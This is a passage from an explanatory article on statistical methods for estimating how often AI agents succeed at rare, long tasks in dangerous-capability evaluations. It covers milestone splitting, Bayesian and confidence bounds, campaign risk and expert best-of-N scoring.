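
If she instead makes 100 runs at each milestone, she can expect about five successes at both. Her estimate is the product of two observed rates. The variance of each rate is 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475, and if the two are independent, the variance of their product is

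(0.05² + 0.000475)² − (0.05²)² ≈ 0.0000026

For 100 complete runs, the variance of the direct estimate is 0.0025 × 0.9975/100, or about 0.0000249, which is 9.6 times that of the milestone estimate. When the true success rate is 0.25%, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points for the milestone estimate and 0.5 for the direct one. Højmark and colleagues simulated the comparison ten million times and found a variance ratio of 9.5.

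The two designs use about the same resources if each milestone is half of the work and every complete run uses its full allowance. If the evaluator stops complete runs as soon as they fail the first milestone, about 190 of them use the same resources as 200 milestone runs. The milestone estimate then has about one fifth of the variance of the direct one, which is still a large reduction but only half the factor found without early stopping.

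Højmark and colleagues also prove that with N runs per milestone, the variance is never higher than with N complete runs. Their proof uses an approximation for the squared relative error of the product:

(standard error / P)² ≈ (1/N) × sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)

where pᵢ is the conditional success probability at milestone i. (The approximation gives a ratio of 10.5 in the example because it leaves out some small terms. The inequality still holds with those terms included.)

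According to this formula, each additional milestone helps less than the one before. If the success rate is still 1/400 and the task is divided into equally hard milestones with 100 runs at each, the standard error falls from 200% of the true rate for complete runs to 65% with two milestones, 38% with four, 30% with eight and 27% with sixteen.

The formula also implies that an uneven division helps little. If the two conditional success probabilities are 1/2 and 1/200 instead of 1/20 each, milestones only halve the variance, because the evaluator still has to estimate a rate of 1/200 from 100 runs. An extra milestone helps her most if she places it inside the part of the task where the agent usually fails.

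### The same idea in rare-event statistics

Statisticians estimate the probabilities of other rare events in much the same way. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) dates their method, called splitting, to the 1950s. Suppose an engineer wants the probability that a river rises to ten metres in a season, but her simulation almost never produces such a flood. She sets intermediate levels at seven, eight and nine metres and simulates a thousand seasons. Whenever the river reaches seven metres, she makes several copies of that season and lets each continue with fresh random weather. She does the same at eight and nine metres. She then estimates the probability by multiplying together the fractions of simulated seasons that got from each level to the next.

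Simulated seasons reach seven metres in different conditions, some with the ground already soaked and some in the last week of the rains. Each copy continues from the conditions of the season it was copied from. Starting an agent from its own saved successes works the same way. Starting it from a golden solution would be like starting every simulation from the same textbook flood.

Multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate when it uses copies of real arrivals, as *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves the same, for any number of copies, for versions that choose the levels during the simulation. But an unbiased estimate is only right on average over many repetitions, so a single estimate can still be far off, especially if few runs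 reach some level.

Højmark and colleagues point to a similar method called subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the probability that a structure fails. It also multiplies conditional probabilities, but the engineer creates new starting points by making small random changes to the cases that reached the current threshold and keeping the changed cases that still reach it. A few successful cases can then produce many distinct starting points. Højmark and colleagues only copied saved runs, so they could never have more distinct starting points than the agent had successes.

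Researchers have applied both techniques to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an adaptive form of splitting, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation. Both papers estimate the probability of rare responses, but neither covers agents working on long tasks.

The evaluator's milestones differ from flood levels in an important way, because an agent can often reach the goal without passing them, whereas a river cannot reach ten metres without passing nine.

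### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for a direct comparison. The tasks involved working in a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and mathematics problems, and each had between two and eight milestones. The researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which favours the method. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o on six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on four.

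The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs per milestone. Both kinds of run used the same prompt, which told the agent to submit an answer at each milestone. A program then checked the answers. The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in the right order, and the right final answer. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted.

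The table shows six of the ten tasks. In the scavenger hunt, the agent goes through a series of folders and text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next file. In the freon volume task, it calculates quantities of freon under various conditions.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Measured rate, strict grading | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
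| fibonacci_square | 3 | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| collatz_sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 72% | 76% |
| food_sales | 2 | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| scavenger_hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| freon_volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |

The method did well under strict grading, where the measured success rate lay within the estimate's 97.5% interval on nine of the ten tasks, all except agent_script. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate lay outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low on all ten.

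The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the estimate, but the measured rates are uncertain too, since each comes from just 100 runs. With that uncertainty included, the gap is small enough to be chance on two of the seven tasks, collatz_sequence and marathon_pace. The gaps on scavenger_hunt, freon_volume and food_sales are far too large to be chance.

The researchers graded the same complete runs both strictly and by final answer, which also shows where the error comes from. On freon_volume, 91 runs had the right final answer, and 58 of those passed under strict grading. The other 33 succeeded without passing the milestones as prescribed. The estimate of 55.6% is close to the share of runs that passed under strict grading, so starting the agent separately at each milestone caused little error. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from leaving out the other 33 runs.

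The pattern is similar across all the tasks. Of the 1,000 complete runs, 582 ended with the right answer, but about a fifth of those (121) failed strict grading. The milestone estimates averaged 44%, while the measured success rates averaged 46% under strict grading and 58% for final answers.

This is good evidence that multiplying can work when the milestones are truly necessary, but it comes mostly from tasks that the agents completed at least a quarter of the time. The DeepMind researchers designed the method for tasks that agents almost never complete. Only agent_script comes close to being such a task, and the estimate for it was off by a factor of thirty on final answers.

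### How agents succeed without the milestones

Højmark and colleagues found several ways in which a successful run can miss the prescribed milestones.

Sometimes the agent can complete the steps in a different order. One of the DeepMind tasks, building a product, required the agent to sign up for an online service and then install the software Flask, but an agent could just as well install Flask first. Crosswords have the same problem, since there are many sensible orders for filling in the answers.

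An agent may also skip a milestone or get past it by luck. In one of the ten tasks, a milestone had twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier milestone could still guess correctly one time in twelve and continue from there.

Other agents take a route that the evaluator did not foresee. Højmark and colleagues expected a model to use kilometres per hour in one problem, but it used marathons per hour. An intermediate answer in an unexpected unit fails the check even if the final answer is right.

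Finally, the grader can fail to record an agent's progress. Some agents used the wrong syntax for a submission or forgot to submit. Others correctly guessed the output of a long program without running it. A human grader would catch some of these cases, so this part of the error may be smaller in the DeepMind researchers' own tests, where people oversaw the runs. However, the prompt in the ten-task experiment told agents which intermediate answers to submit, which probably kept them closer to the prescribed path than a prompt stating only the goal would have.

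Open-ended tasks can be completed in many more ways. An agent asked to build a website for hexagonal chess can choose among many web frameworks and ways of representing the board, but a golden solution for the later milestones commits it to particular choices. The DeepMind researchers had trouble defining milestones for their computer worm task because the right steps depended heavily on how another language model behaved. Højmark and colleagues consider the Bitcoin wallet task one of the few that suit the method well, since it is hard to imagine creating a wallet before downloading the software or generating an address before creating the wallet.

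An evaluator can reduce the error by making her checks less specific. A check that accepts speeds in any unit, or any working version of the program, excludes fewer successful runs. If agents can pass two milestones in either order, she can also combine them into one. But each combined milestone is harder to pass, so she loses some of the reduction in variance.

Correcting the product afterwards is harder. With enough complete runs, she could measure what share of successes missed the milestones, as in the comparison of the two grading rules, and raise her estimate accordingly. But she needs the method for tasks on which she has no successful complete runs. She could measure the share on an easier version of the task, though she would have to assume that agents find alternative routes equally often on the harder one.

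### The task with seven starting states

On agent_script, the estimate was too low even under strict grading. The agent, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven produced poor solutions. For the second milestone, Højmark and colleagues started all 100 runs from copies of those seven.

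The resulting estimate for the whole task was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. These figures imply that the agent passed the second milestone at most once in its 100 runs. When the researchers repeated the second milestone from a golden solution, the estimate rose about fortyfold to 4.3%, which means that the agent passed that milestone more than half the time.

The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, which falls between the two estimates but comes from a single success in 100 complete runs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, a range that includes both estimates. There are therefore too few complete runs to tell whether the true rate lies between the estimates or which start gave the better one.

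Three of the 100 runs ended with the right answer, which would be extremely unlikely at a true rate of 0.1% but unsurprising at 4.3%. This doesn't show that the golden start is the better method, because two errors may have happened to cancel. The clean solution probably made the second milestone too easy, while the milestones left out some successful runs.

The seven saved runs were also a very small sample of the states the agent can reach. Suppose one in ten of its passing solutions is good enough to build on. The chance that none of seven is good is 0.9^7, or 48%. In nearly half of repetitions of the experiment, the evaluator would start every run at the second milestone from a poor solution, and her estimate would be too low. In the other repetitions it would usually be too high, because one good solution in seven is more than one in ten. In theory, splitting gives the right estimate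 on average, but any single experiment can be badly wrong.

To solve this problem, the evaluator needs more distinct starts, because extra runs at the second milestone would all start from the same seven solutions. To get about 50 distinct starts, she would have to run the first milestone about 700 times. The published intervals don't reflect the problem, because the formula treats the 100 runs as independent. She can at least check for it by counting successes separately for each saved start. If a few starts produce nearly all the successes, her sample is too small.

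### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the ten-task experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that benchmarks routinely make this kind of comparison. An evaluator would measure the success rate of each stage from a declared starting state, multiply the rates to predict success on complete runs, and only then measure it. They suggest reporting the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the measured one, which is −0.49 for freon_volume and −0.70 for scavenger_hunt. Negative values mean that agents did better than predicted.

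None of the nine earlier studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed carried out their full protocol, which also includes testing what causes any gap and checking whether the result depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Their review does not include a study by Højmark and colleagues, which did measure the stages, multiply the rates and compare the product with complete runs.

Some recent benchmarks compare prepared starting states with the agent's own. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents develop seven real software projects through 98 milestones. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from a correct version of the code, but at most 38% when they had to build on their own earlier work. This gap shows how much an agent's own states can matter, but it doesn't test the milestone method, because the scores combine new features completed with old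 features left intact and so aren't success rates that can be multiplied.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to such a test. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in three configurations each, on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Most chains have three bugs. In one mode, the agent tries to fix each bug in code where human developers have already fixed the earlier ones. In another, it works through the whole chain, and its own earlier changes stay in the code.

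Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs with the human fixes in place, but 36.5% in code they had modified themselves. Some of their fixes had damaged the code for later work. In one chain, the human fix changed four files, but an agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed.

The results for whole chains are more relevant to the milestone method. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from the human fixes, and in 17.0% when they worked through the chains in their own code. Because the attempts from the human fixes were separate, the 20.0% is in effect a milestone estimate from golden solutions, averaged over all the chains. It was too high by about a sixth, a much smaller error than the drop from 58.9% to 36.5% would suggest.

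The difference arises because Jin and colleagues let agents continue after failing to fix a bug. The 36.5% includes many attempts in code where an earlier bug was still present, whereas the chain rule requires the success rate after all earlier bugs have been fixed. Cubing 36.5% would give about 5%, less than a third of the measured rate.

The comparison has weaknesses. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs from golden starts, which may have raised the golden figure. Results also varied by model. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 completed 23% of chains from golden starts and 25% in its own code, though with 100 chains a two-point difference could easily be chance. The benchmark also cannot reveal the main error that Højmark and colleagues found, because fixing every bug is the only way to complete a chain.

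## What a record of failures can rule out

If an agent fails every run at one milestone, its observed success rate there is zero. The estimate for the whole task, which is the product of the milestone rates, is then also zero, however well the agent did at the other milestones. The DeepMind researchers got this result on a task called "Implement paper", which they had divided into four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, two Google models, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a "clean sheet". The true success rate could still be above zero, and a developer needs to know how high it could be.

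### A uniform prior for each milestone

In the DeepMind researchers' Bayesian version of the method, the evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible success rates that describes her beliefs before any run. She uses the results to update it to a posterior. The researchers chose a uniform prior for each milestone, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

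If the true rate at a milestone is θ, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − θ)^n. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to this chance, and scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the density

(n + 1) × (1 − θ)^n

The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/12 after ten failures. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) also derives its upper limits. With probability 1 − α, the rate is below

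1 − α^(1/(n + 1))

For ten failures and a probability of 97.5%, this limit, called a credible bound, is 28.5%. The classical limit behind the rule of three needs no prior. Its formula has n in place of n + 1, which gives 30.8% at the same confidence. For a single milestone, then, a uniform prior lowers the upper limit as much as one more failed run would.

For four milestones with independent posteriors, the expected success rate on the whole task is the product of the four means, (1/12)^4, or one in 20,736. Multiplying the four upper limits of 28.5% gives about one in 150, which overstates the upper limit for the whole task because all four rates are very unlikely to be near their limits at once. The DeepMind researchers instead combined the full distributions and reported a 97.5% credible bound of less than one in 2,700 for success in one complete trial.

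### How the division into milestones changes the answer

Multiplying several uniform priors together amounts to a strong assumption, even though each one seems weak on its own. Each has a mean of 1/2, so with four milestones the expected success rate on the whole task is 1 in 16 before the agent has made any runs. With ten milestones it is 1 in 1,024.

An evaluator can therefore lower her estimate just by adding milestones. Suppose she adds a check halfway through each of the four steps and finds that none of the agent's forty runs reached a new check. All forty now count as failures on the first halves. She has no runs from the second halves, so the expected success rate there is still 1/2. Her estimate becomes (1/12 × 1/2)^4, or one in 331,776, which is sixteen times lower than before, although she has learned nothing new about the agent.

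If an evaluator makes forty runs in total and all fail, her estimate of the chance of success on the whole task depends mostly on how many milestones she divides the runs among. It is one in 42 if she treats the task as a single milestone, one in 484 with two milestones, one in 20,736 with four and about one in 5.8 million with eight.

The same thing happens with an agent that never fails. If it passes all ten runs at each of ten milestones, its expected success rate at each is 11/12, and the estimate for the whole task is (11/12)^10, or 42%. If the evaluator had instead watched ten complete runs succeed and treated the task as a single milestone, she would have estimated 92%.

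She could choose priors that keep the expected rate for the whole task at 50% however she divides it. With four milestones, the prior for each milestone needs a mean of 84%. One simple prior with this mean has a density proportional to θ^4.3. After ten failures at each milestone, it gives an expected rate of 32% per milestone and about one in 90 for the whole task. That is 230 times the estimate that uniform priors give from the same forty failures.

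*Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) lists three priors that statisticians often use when they have no prior information: the uniform prior, Jeffreys' prior and Haldane's prior. Jeffreys' prior gives more weight than the uniform prior to rates near 0 and 1. After ten failures it gives a mean rate of 1/22, so the estimate for four milestones is one in 234,256. Haldane's prior gives still more weight to the extremes, and its estimate is the observed rate, which here is zero. *Application of Bayesian probability theory to the measurement of binomial data*, a paper on particle physics, calls a prior of this kind unsatisfactory for upper limits, because a physicist who saw no events pass a filter would have to conclude that none ever will.

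If every run fails, more runs will not bring the estimates from the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior closer together in ratio. After n failures at a milestone, the uniform prior gives a mean of 1/(n + 2) and Jeffreys' prior gives 1/(2n + 2), so the ratio between them approaches two as n grows. Over four milestones, the estimates differ by a factor of 11 after ten failures at each and by almost 16 after a thousand.

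### A bound that needs no prior

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' preprint, dated October 2026, uses no priors. The evaluator fixes the number of runs at each milestone in advance and certifies the agent only if every run fails. This procedure is meant to guarantee that the evaluator wrongly certifies the agent at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the agent's true rates.

To find what forty failures support, they consider every combination of four success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time:

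(1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10 × (1 − p₃)^10 × (1 − p₄)^10 ≥ 0.025

Among these combinations, the product is largest when all four rates are equal. Then (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 8.8%. The success rate for one complete trial is therefore at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600, at 97.5% confidence.

Forty failed runs of the whole task would give an upper limit of 8.8% on the agent's success rate. Running the agent on milestones instead lowers the limit by a factor of almost 1,500, but all of this gain depends on assumptions about how the milestones fit together. Without any assumption about how the agent's errors at different milestones are related, the forty milestone failures would support a limit of only about 9%, no better than forty complete runs.

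The confidence bound of one in 16,600 is lower than the DeepMind researchers' credible bound of one in 2,700, though both use the figure 97.5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't compare the two because the bounds mean different things. The credible bound describes what someone with uniform priors should believe after seeing the failures, while the confidence bound describes how often the procedure would be wrong for an agent with given rates. Someone with uniform priors starts out almost 99% sure that the success rate is above one in 16,600, and forty failures don't fully overcome that belief.

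The confidence bound also doesn't fall when the evaluator splits milestones without running new tests. It allows for an untested milestone having a success rate of 100%, so the extra factor is 1 instead of 1/2. The bound does fall, to about one in 276 million, if she spreads her forty runs over eight milestones and every run fails. She can rely on that figure only to the extent that she can show the task really has eight separate hurdles.

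A single success at any tested milestone also prevents the evaluator from issuing a certificate, even if the agent is harmless. An agent with a true success rate of 2% at each of four milestones would complete the task about once in six million trials, but it would pass at least one of the forty milestone runs 55% of the time.

### From one trial to many

If the success rate were one in 2,700 and every trial were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 trials would be 31%. Keeping that chance to 1% or less would limit the agent to 27 trials. The DeepMind researchers gave a bound for one trial but no guarantee for a campaign, which is a series of attempts that needs only one success.

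The calculation also assumes that every trial starts from the beginning, which is often unrealistic. An agent that fails to generate a Bitcoin address still has the wallet software on its computer, and its next attempt can start from there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk from a campaign depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They count each try at a milestone as one attempt, so a trial that starts from the beginning and fails at the third milestone uses three attempts.

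Suppose that a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with probability p, and it can make B attempts in total. At one extreme, every failure sends the agent back to the start (full reset). It then has to pass all k milestones in a row. Such a streak could begin at the first attempt, the second, and so on up to attempt B − k + 1, and each possible streak succeeds with probability at most p^k. Adding these up gives an upper bound on the chance of completing the task:

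(B − k + 1) × p^k ≈ B × p^k

The approximation is good when B is large and both p and B × p^k are small. A small p means the agent nearly always fails at the first milestone, so almost every attempt is a fresh start. Adding up the streaks counts hardly any campaign twice when B × p^k is small.

At the other extreme, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and a failure costs only one attempt (full retention). Now it needs k successes anywhere among its B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts those are, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and each choice succeeds with probability p^k. The chance of completing the task is therefore about

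(B × p)^k / k!

This requires the stronger condition that B × p itself is small. B × p is roughly the expected number of milestones the agent will pass in the whole campaign, so the formula applies only if the agent will probably pass none.

If a task has four milestones, p is one in 1,000, and each campaign allows 100 attempts, the agent completes the task in about one in ten billion campaigns under full reset, one in 200 million with a single checkpoint after the second milestone, and one in 240,000 under full retention, where it keeps all its progress. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of completion under full reset, multiplies it by 4 with the checkpoint, and multiplies it by 16 under full retention.

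### The same forty failures, two conclusions

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this analysis to the DeepMind researchers' record. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing "Implement paper" might exceed 1%, again at 97.5% confidence. The highest equal rate compatible with the forty failures is 8.8%, so under full reset the risk is at most

(B − 3) × 0.088^4

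This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

The true limit is a little higher, because the formula treats every attempt as a possible fresh start, but an agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second has used two attempts on one try. To allow for this, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ran a computer search that divided the possible combinations of rates into more than a million small regions and rounded every calculation towards higher risk. They found that the record supports 185 attempts. At 186, four equal rates of 8.8% give a risk slightly above 1%. The limit is 166 when counted in complete trials.

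If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty failures are enough to keep the estimated risk below 1% for only 10 attempts. At a rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. (These percentages come from the exact binomial distribution, because the formula (B × p)^k / k! is inaccurate when B × p is close to 1.) An agent with these rates would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. Depending on what a failure erases, a developer could therefore cite the same record as evidence of a risk below 1% or be unable to rule out near-certain success.

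The table shows how the limits change with the record and the target. Unless otherwise noted, the task has four milestones with ten failures each, the risk is at most 1% and the confidence is 97.5%. The full-reset column gives the limits from the formula, without the computer search.

| Change | Attempts, full reset | Attempts, progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 10 |
| 5 failures per milestone | 15 | 6 |
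| 20 failures per milestone | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures per milestone | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
| Risk of at most 0.1% | 19 | 6 |
| Risk of at most 10% | 1,663 | 20 |
| 95% confidence | 371 | 12 |

If an evaluator records 20 failures per milestone instead of 10, she can allow about fourteen times as many attempts under full reset, but fewer than twice as many if the agent keeps its progress. If deployed agents can save their work, she has to test about as much as she expects them to try. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, she would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

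Under full reset, the number of attempts an evaluator can certify rises steeply with the number of milestones. If she describes a task as six milestones instead of three, she can certify 222,455 attempts instead of 8 with only twice as many runs. This gives her a strong incentive to divide the task finely, but the result is valid only if all six milestones are necessary and a failure at any of them erases all progress.

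### Where to spend the tests

If the evaluator spreads forty runs over only three of the four milestones, she has no evidence about the fourth and must assume that the agent always passes it. Her bound for one trial then rises from one in 16,600 to about one in 1,500. Under full reset or full retention, she should therefore test all the milestones about equally. For full retention, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that an equal split is best for any number of attempts. For full reset, they prove this only in the limit of many attempts and rare success, though an equal split was also very close to the best in their small examples.

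An evaluator should divide her tests differently if the agent can save its progress at a checkpoint. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 1% of the time and keeps its progress once it has passed the first three. Passing three in a row takes about a million attempts on average, so an agent with 10,000 attempts has roughly a 1% chance of reaching the checkpoint. If it does, it needs about 100 more attempts on average to pass the last milestone, and it will almost certainly succeed if enough attempts remain. The risk therefore depends almost entirely on the first three milestones, so the evaluator should divide nearly all her tests equally among them.

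With a smaller budget, such as 200 attempts, the last milestone is also an obstacle, because the agent could reach the checkpoint and then run out of attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the last milestone should then get about half as many tests as each of the others. Before designing the tests, an evaluator therefore needs to know roughly how many attempts the agent will have. If she decides which milestones count after seeing the results, the stated confidence no longer applies.

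She can also skip steps that the agent is sure to pass, such as a scripted installation. These steps add no difficulty, but they use up attempts under full reset. If the first step of a two-step task always succeeds, each try uses two attempts, which halves the risk for a given budget. In a six-step example where three steps always succeed, accounting for this reduced the failures needed for a budget of 100 attempts from 78 to 63.

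### The transport assumption

All of these certificates depend on the transport assumption, which the milestone runs don't test. In a campaign, the agent reaches each milestone by itself, perhaps after many failures, with whatever files, notes and instructions it has gathered on the way. The certificates hold only if its chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the true rate from the prepared situation. As with any milestone estimate, there must also be no other route to the goal, and a failure must erase the progress that the certificate assumes is lost.

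The prepared situations may be realistic for a first attempt but not for later ones. By its fiftieth attempt, an agent may have read dozens of error messages or received better instructions from a user. Ten fresh runs per milestone don't measure how it would do then.

Memory can undermine the certificate as much as saved files can. Without memory, an agent that passes each of four milestones 8.8% of the time and has to start again after every failure needs about 18,200 attempts at milestones, on average, to complete the task. If it keeps notes that let it reliably repeat any milestone it has passed, it needs only about 108, even though a failure still deletes its files and its pass rate on new milestones is still 8.8%. That average is well within the 169 attempts for which the certificate put the risk at no more than 1%.

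The evaluator can check part of the assumption by starting some runs from situations that the agent reached by itself and giving it the notes and error messages from its earlier failures. If the agent starts passing milestones that it always failed from a fresh start, both the assumption and the certificate are false. If it keeps failing, the assumption becomes more plausible, but only for histories like the ones she tried.

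## Estimating ability from expert help and hints

When an agent fails every run at a milestone, the failures don't show whether it needed only one hint to pass or couldn't even begin. The DeepMind researchers had an expert help the agent through such milestones and used the amount of help to estimate how likely the agent was to pass without help.

### Expert best-of-N

The researchers' procedure is called expert best-of-N. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, an open-source version of their tests in a collection run by the AI Security Institute, reserves it for milestones at which the agent has failed all ten unguided runs. The evaluator repeats four actions at every step:

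1. She has the agent propose N possible next actions instead of one. The DeepMind researchers used N = 16.
2. She removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability that the model gave to the whole text of each, with the most probable first.
3. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The agent carries it out.
4. If that action was at rank i, she charges the agent log2(i(i+1)) bits of help.

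At the end she adds up the bits. Each bit halves the implied chance of unaided success, so her estimate is

P = 2^(−total bits)

which is the same as multiplying the numbers 1/(i(i+1)) over all the steps.

| Rank of the expert's choice | Bits charged | Factor in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1/30 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1/110 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

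Suppose an agent never generates a Bitcoin address by itself, but does so in four steps when an expert picks the actions at ranks 1, 3, 1 and 2. The expert provides 8.2 bits of help, and the implied chance is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or one in 288. If the agent passed the first of two earlier milestones in five of its ten runs and the second in two, the estimate for the whole task is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1/288, or one in 2,880.

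The formula comes from information theory. With the most efficient code, reporting an outcome of probability p takes −log2(p) bits on average. The DeepMind researchers assumed that the expert's choice falls at rank i with probability 1/(i(i+1)), which gives the charge of log2(i(i+1)). These probabilities add up to one because each of them is a difference between two neighbouring fractions:

1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1)

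In the sum (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) and so on, everything cancels except the first 1 and the last fraction. The probabilities of the first 16 ranks add up to 16/17, leaving 1/17 for ranks beyond the end of the list. Højmark and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable choice because it assigns more bits to less probable actions without penalizing low ranks as heavily as some alternatives. If the assumed probability were 1/2^i, for example, the sixteenth action would get 16 bits instead of 8.1.

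If the actions come in random order, each has the same unknown chance of being useful, and every value of that chance is equally plausible, then the first useful action is at position i with exactly the assumed probability, 1/(i(i+1)). But this is the probability of the expert's choice, and the evaluator wants to know how often the agent would have taken a useful action by itself.

### The one-bit minimum

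Each step counts as one bit of expert help, even if the expert always picks the first action on the list. Twenty steps that the agent would never get wrong therefore add up to 20 bits, which implies a one in 1,048,576 chance of success.

Højmark and colleagues use this to prove that no formula can convert bits into success rates. They compare an easy task with few bits to a hard task with many, then extend the easy task by requiring the agent to print "hello world" repeatedly after finishing it. Each repetition adds to the number of bits but hardly changes the success rate. Eventually the two tasks have about the same number of bits, but the agent still nearly always completes the easy one and rarely completes the hard one. They think a different prior might reduce the problem slightly but could not remove it.

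The error is largest on easy steps. If the actions come in random order and the list is long enough to contain a useful one, the average factor at each step can be calculated:

| Share of the agent's actions that are useful | Average factor from expert best-of-N |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

So the formula is nearly right on average when useful actions are rare. This partly supports the method, because the DeepMind researchers meant it for milestones that agents never pass. But a milestone can contain one hard step and a dozen routine ones, and the routine ones would reduce the estimate by a factor of about 4,000.

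The factors also vary a lot around these averages. When 10% of actions are useful, more than half of the expert's choices fall at the seventh action or later, for a factor of 1/56 or less. Occasional first-place choices, with a factor of 1/2, raise the average, so an evaluator who does only a few guided runs will usually get an estimate well below it. Sorting actions by probability changes these figures too. It moves useful actions up the list if the model also gives them the highest probabilities, but it tends to move long actions down, because a longer text usually has a lower total probability.

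### The correct weight

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate a rare event from a process that makes it common. In importance sampling, they draw cases from a distribution that produces the event more often, then give each case a weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of case x in the process they care about and q(x) is its probability in the process they sampled from, the correct weight is

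w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N has the same structure. The expert makes good actions common, and 1/(i(i+1)) serves as the weight.

Suppose that 4% of an agent's own actions at some step are of type A, 1% are of type B and the rest are useless. After A, the agent finishes the task half the time, and after B it always finishes. Its unaided success rate is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, or 3%. An expert who knows this prefers B, so guided runs continue with A 20% of the time and with B 80% of the time, and 90% of them succeed. The correct weights are 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 for A and 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 for B. With these weights the estimate is

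0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.0125 × 1 = 0.03

which is the unaided rate again. At a step where almost any action helps, the expert changes little, so p(x) and q(x) are nearly equal and the weight should be close to 1. Expert best-of-N never gives a weight above 1/2.

Calculating q(x) is difficult because it depends on the expert. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate p(x), but she can't look up how often a person would choose a given action from a random list. The weights also can't correct for successful runs that the expert never allows, such as those that begin with an apparent mistake. These runs have a q(x) of zero, so they are missing from the estimate.

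The weight is simple if the expert reads the actions in random order and takes the first useful one. Useful actions then appear in guided runs in the same proportions as in the agent's own behaviour, so they all have the same weight, which is the share of the agent's actions that are useful. In the example, this share is 5%. Guided runs would continue with A 80% of the time and B 20%, so 60% would succeed, and the estimate is 5% of 60%, or 3%.

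### Counting the useful actions

The paper that tested expert best-of-N also proposes a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio, which estimates this share directly. The agent again proposes N actions at each step, but the evaluator keeps the duplicates, because an action the agent proposes often should count more than once. The expert counts how many of the N make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. If 3 of 10 actions make progress at the first step, 8 of 10 at the second and 5 of 10 at the third, the estimate is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12%.

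The researchers combined the counts with a Bayesian calculation like the one for milestones, but with a much weaker prior, equivalent to adding one fiftieth of a success and one fiftieth of a failure at each step. When all ten actions at a step make progress, the step's estimated success rate is 99.8%, and the estimated chance of succeeding at twenty such steps in a row is 96%. With a uniform prior, the estimate for twenty steps would have been 18%.

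The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that an action which makes no progress makes the whole run fail. If 3 of 10 actions help, the method treats the other 7 as failures, although the agent might have noticed the problem and tried something else. This makes the estimate too low, and the error should grow as models get better at correcting themselves.

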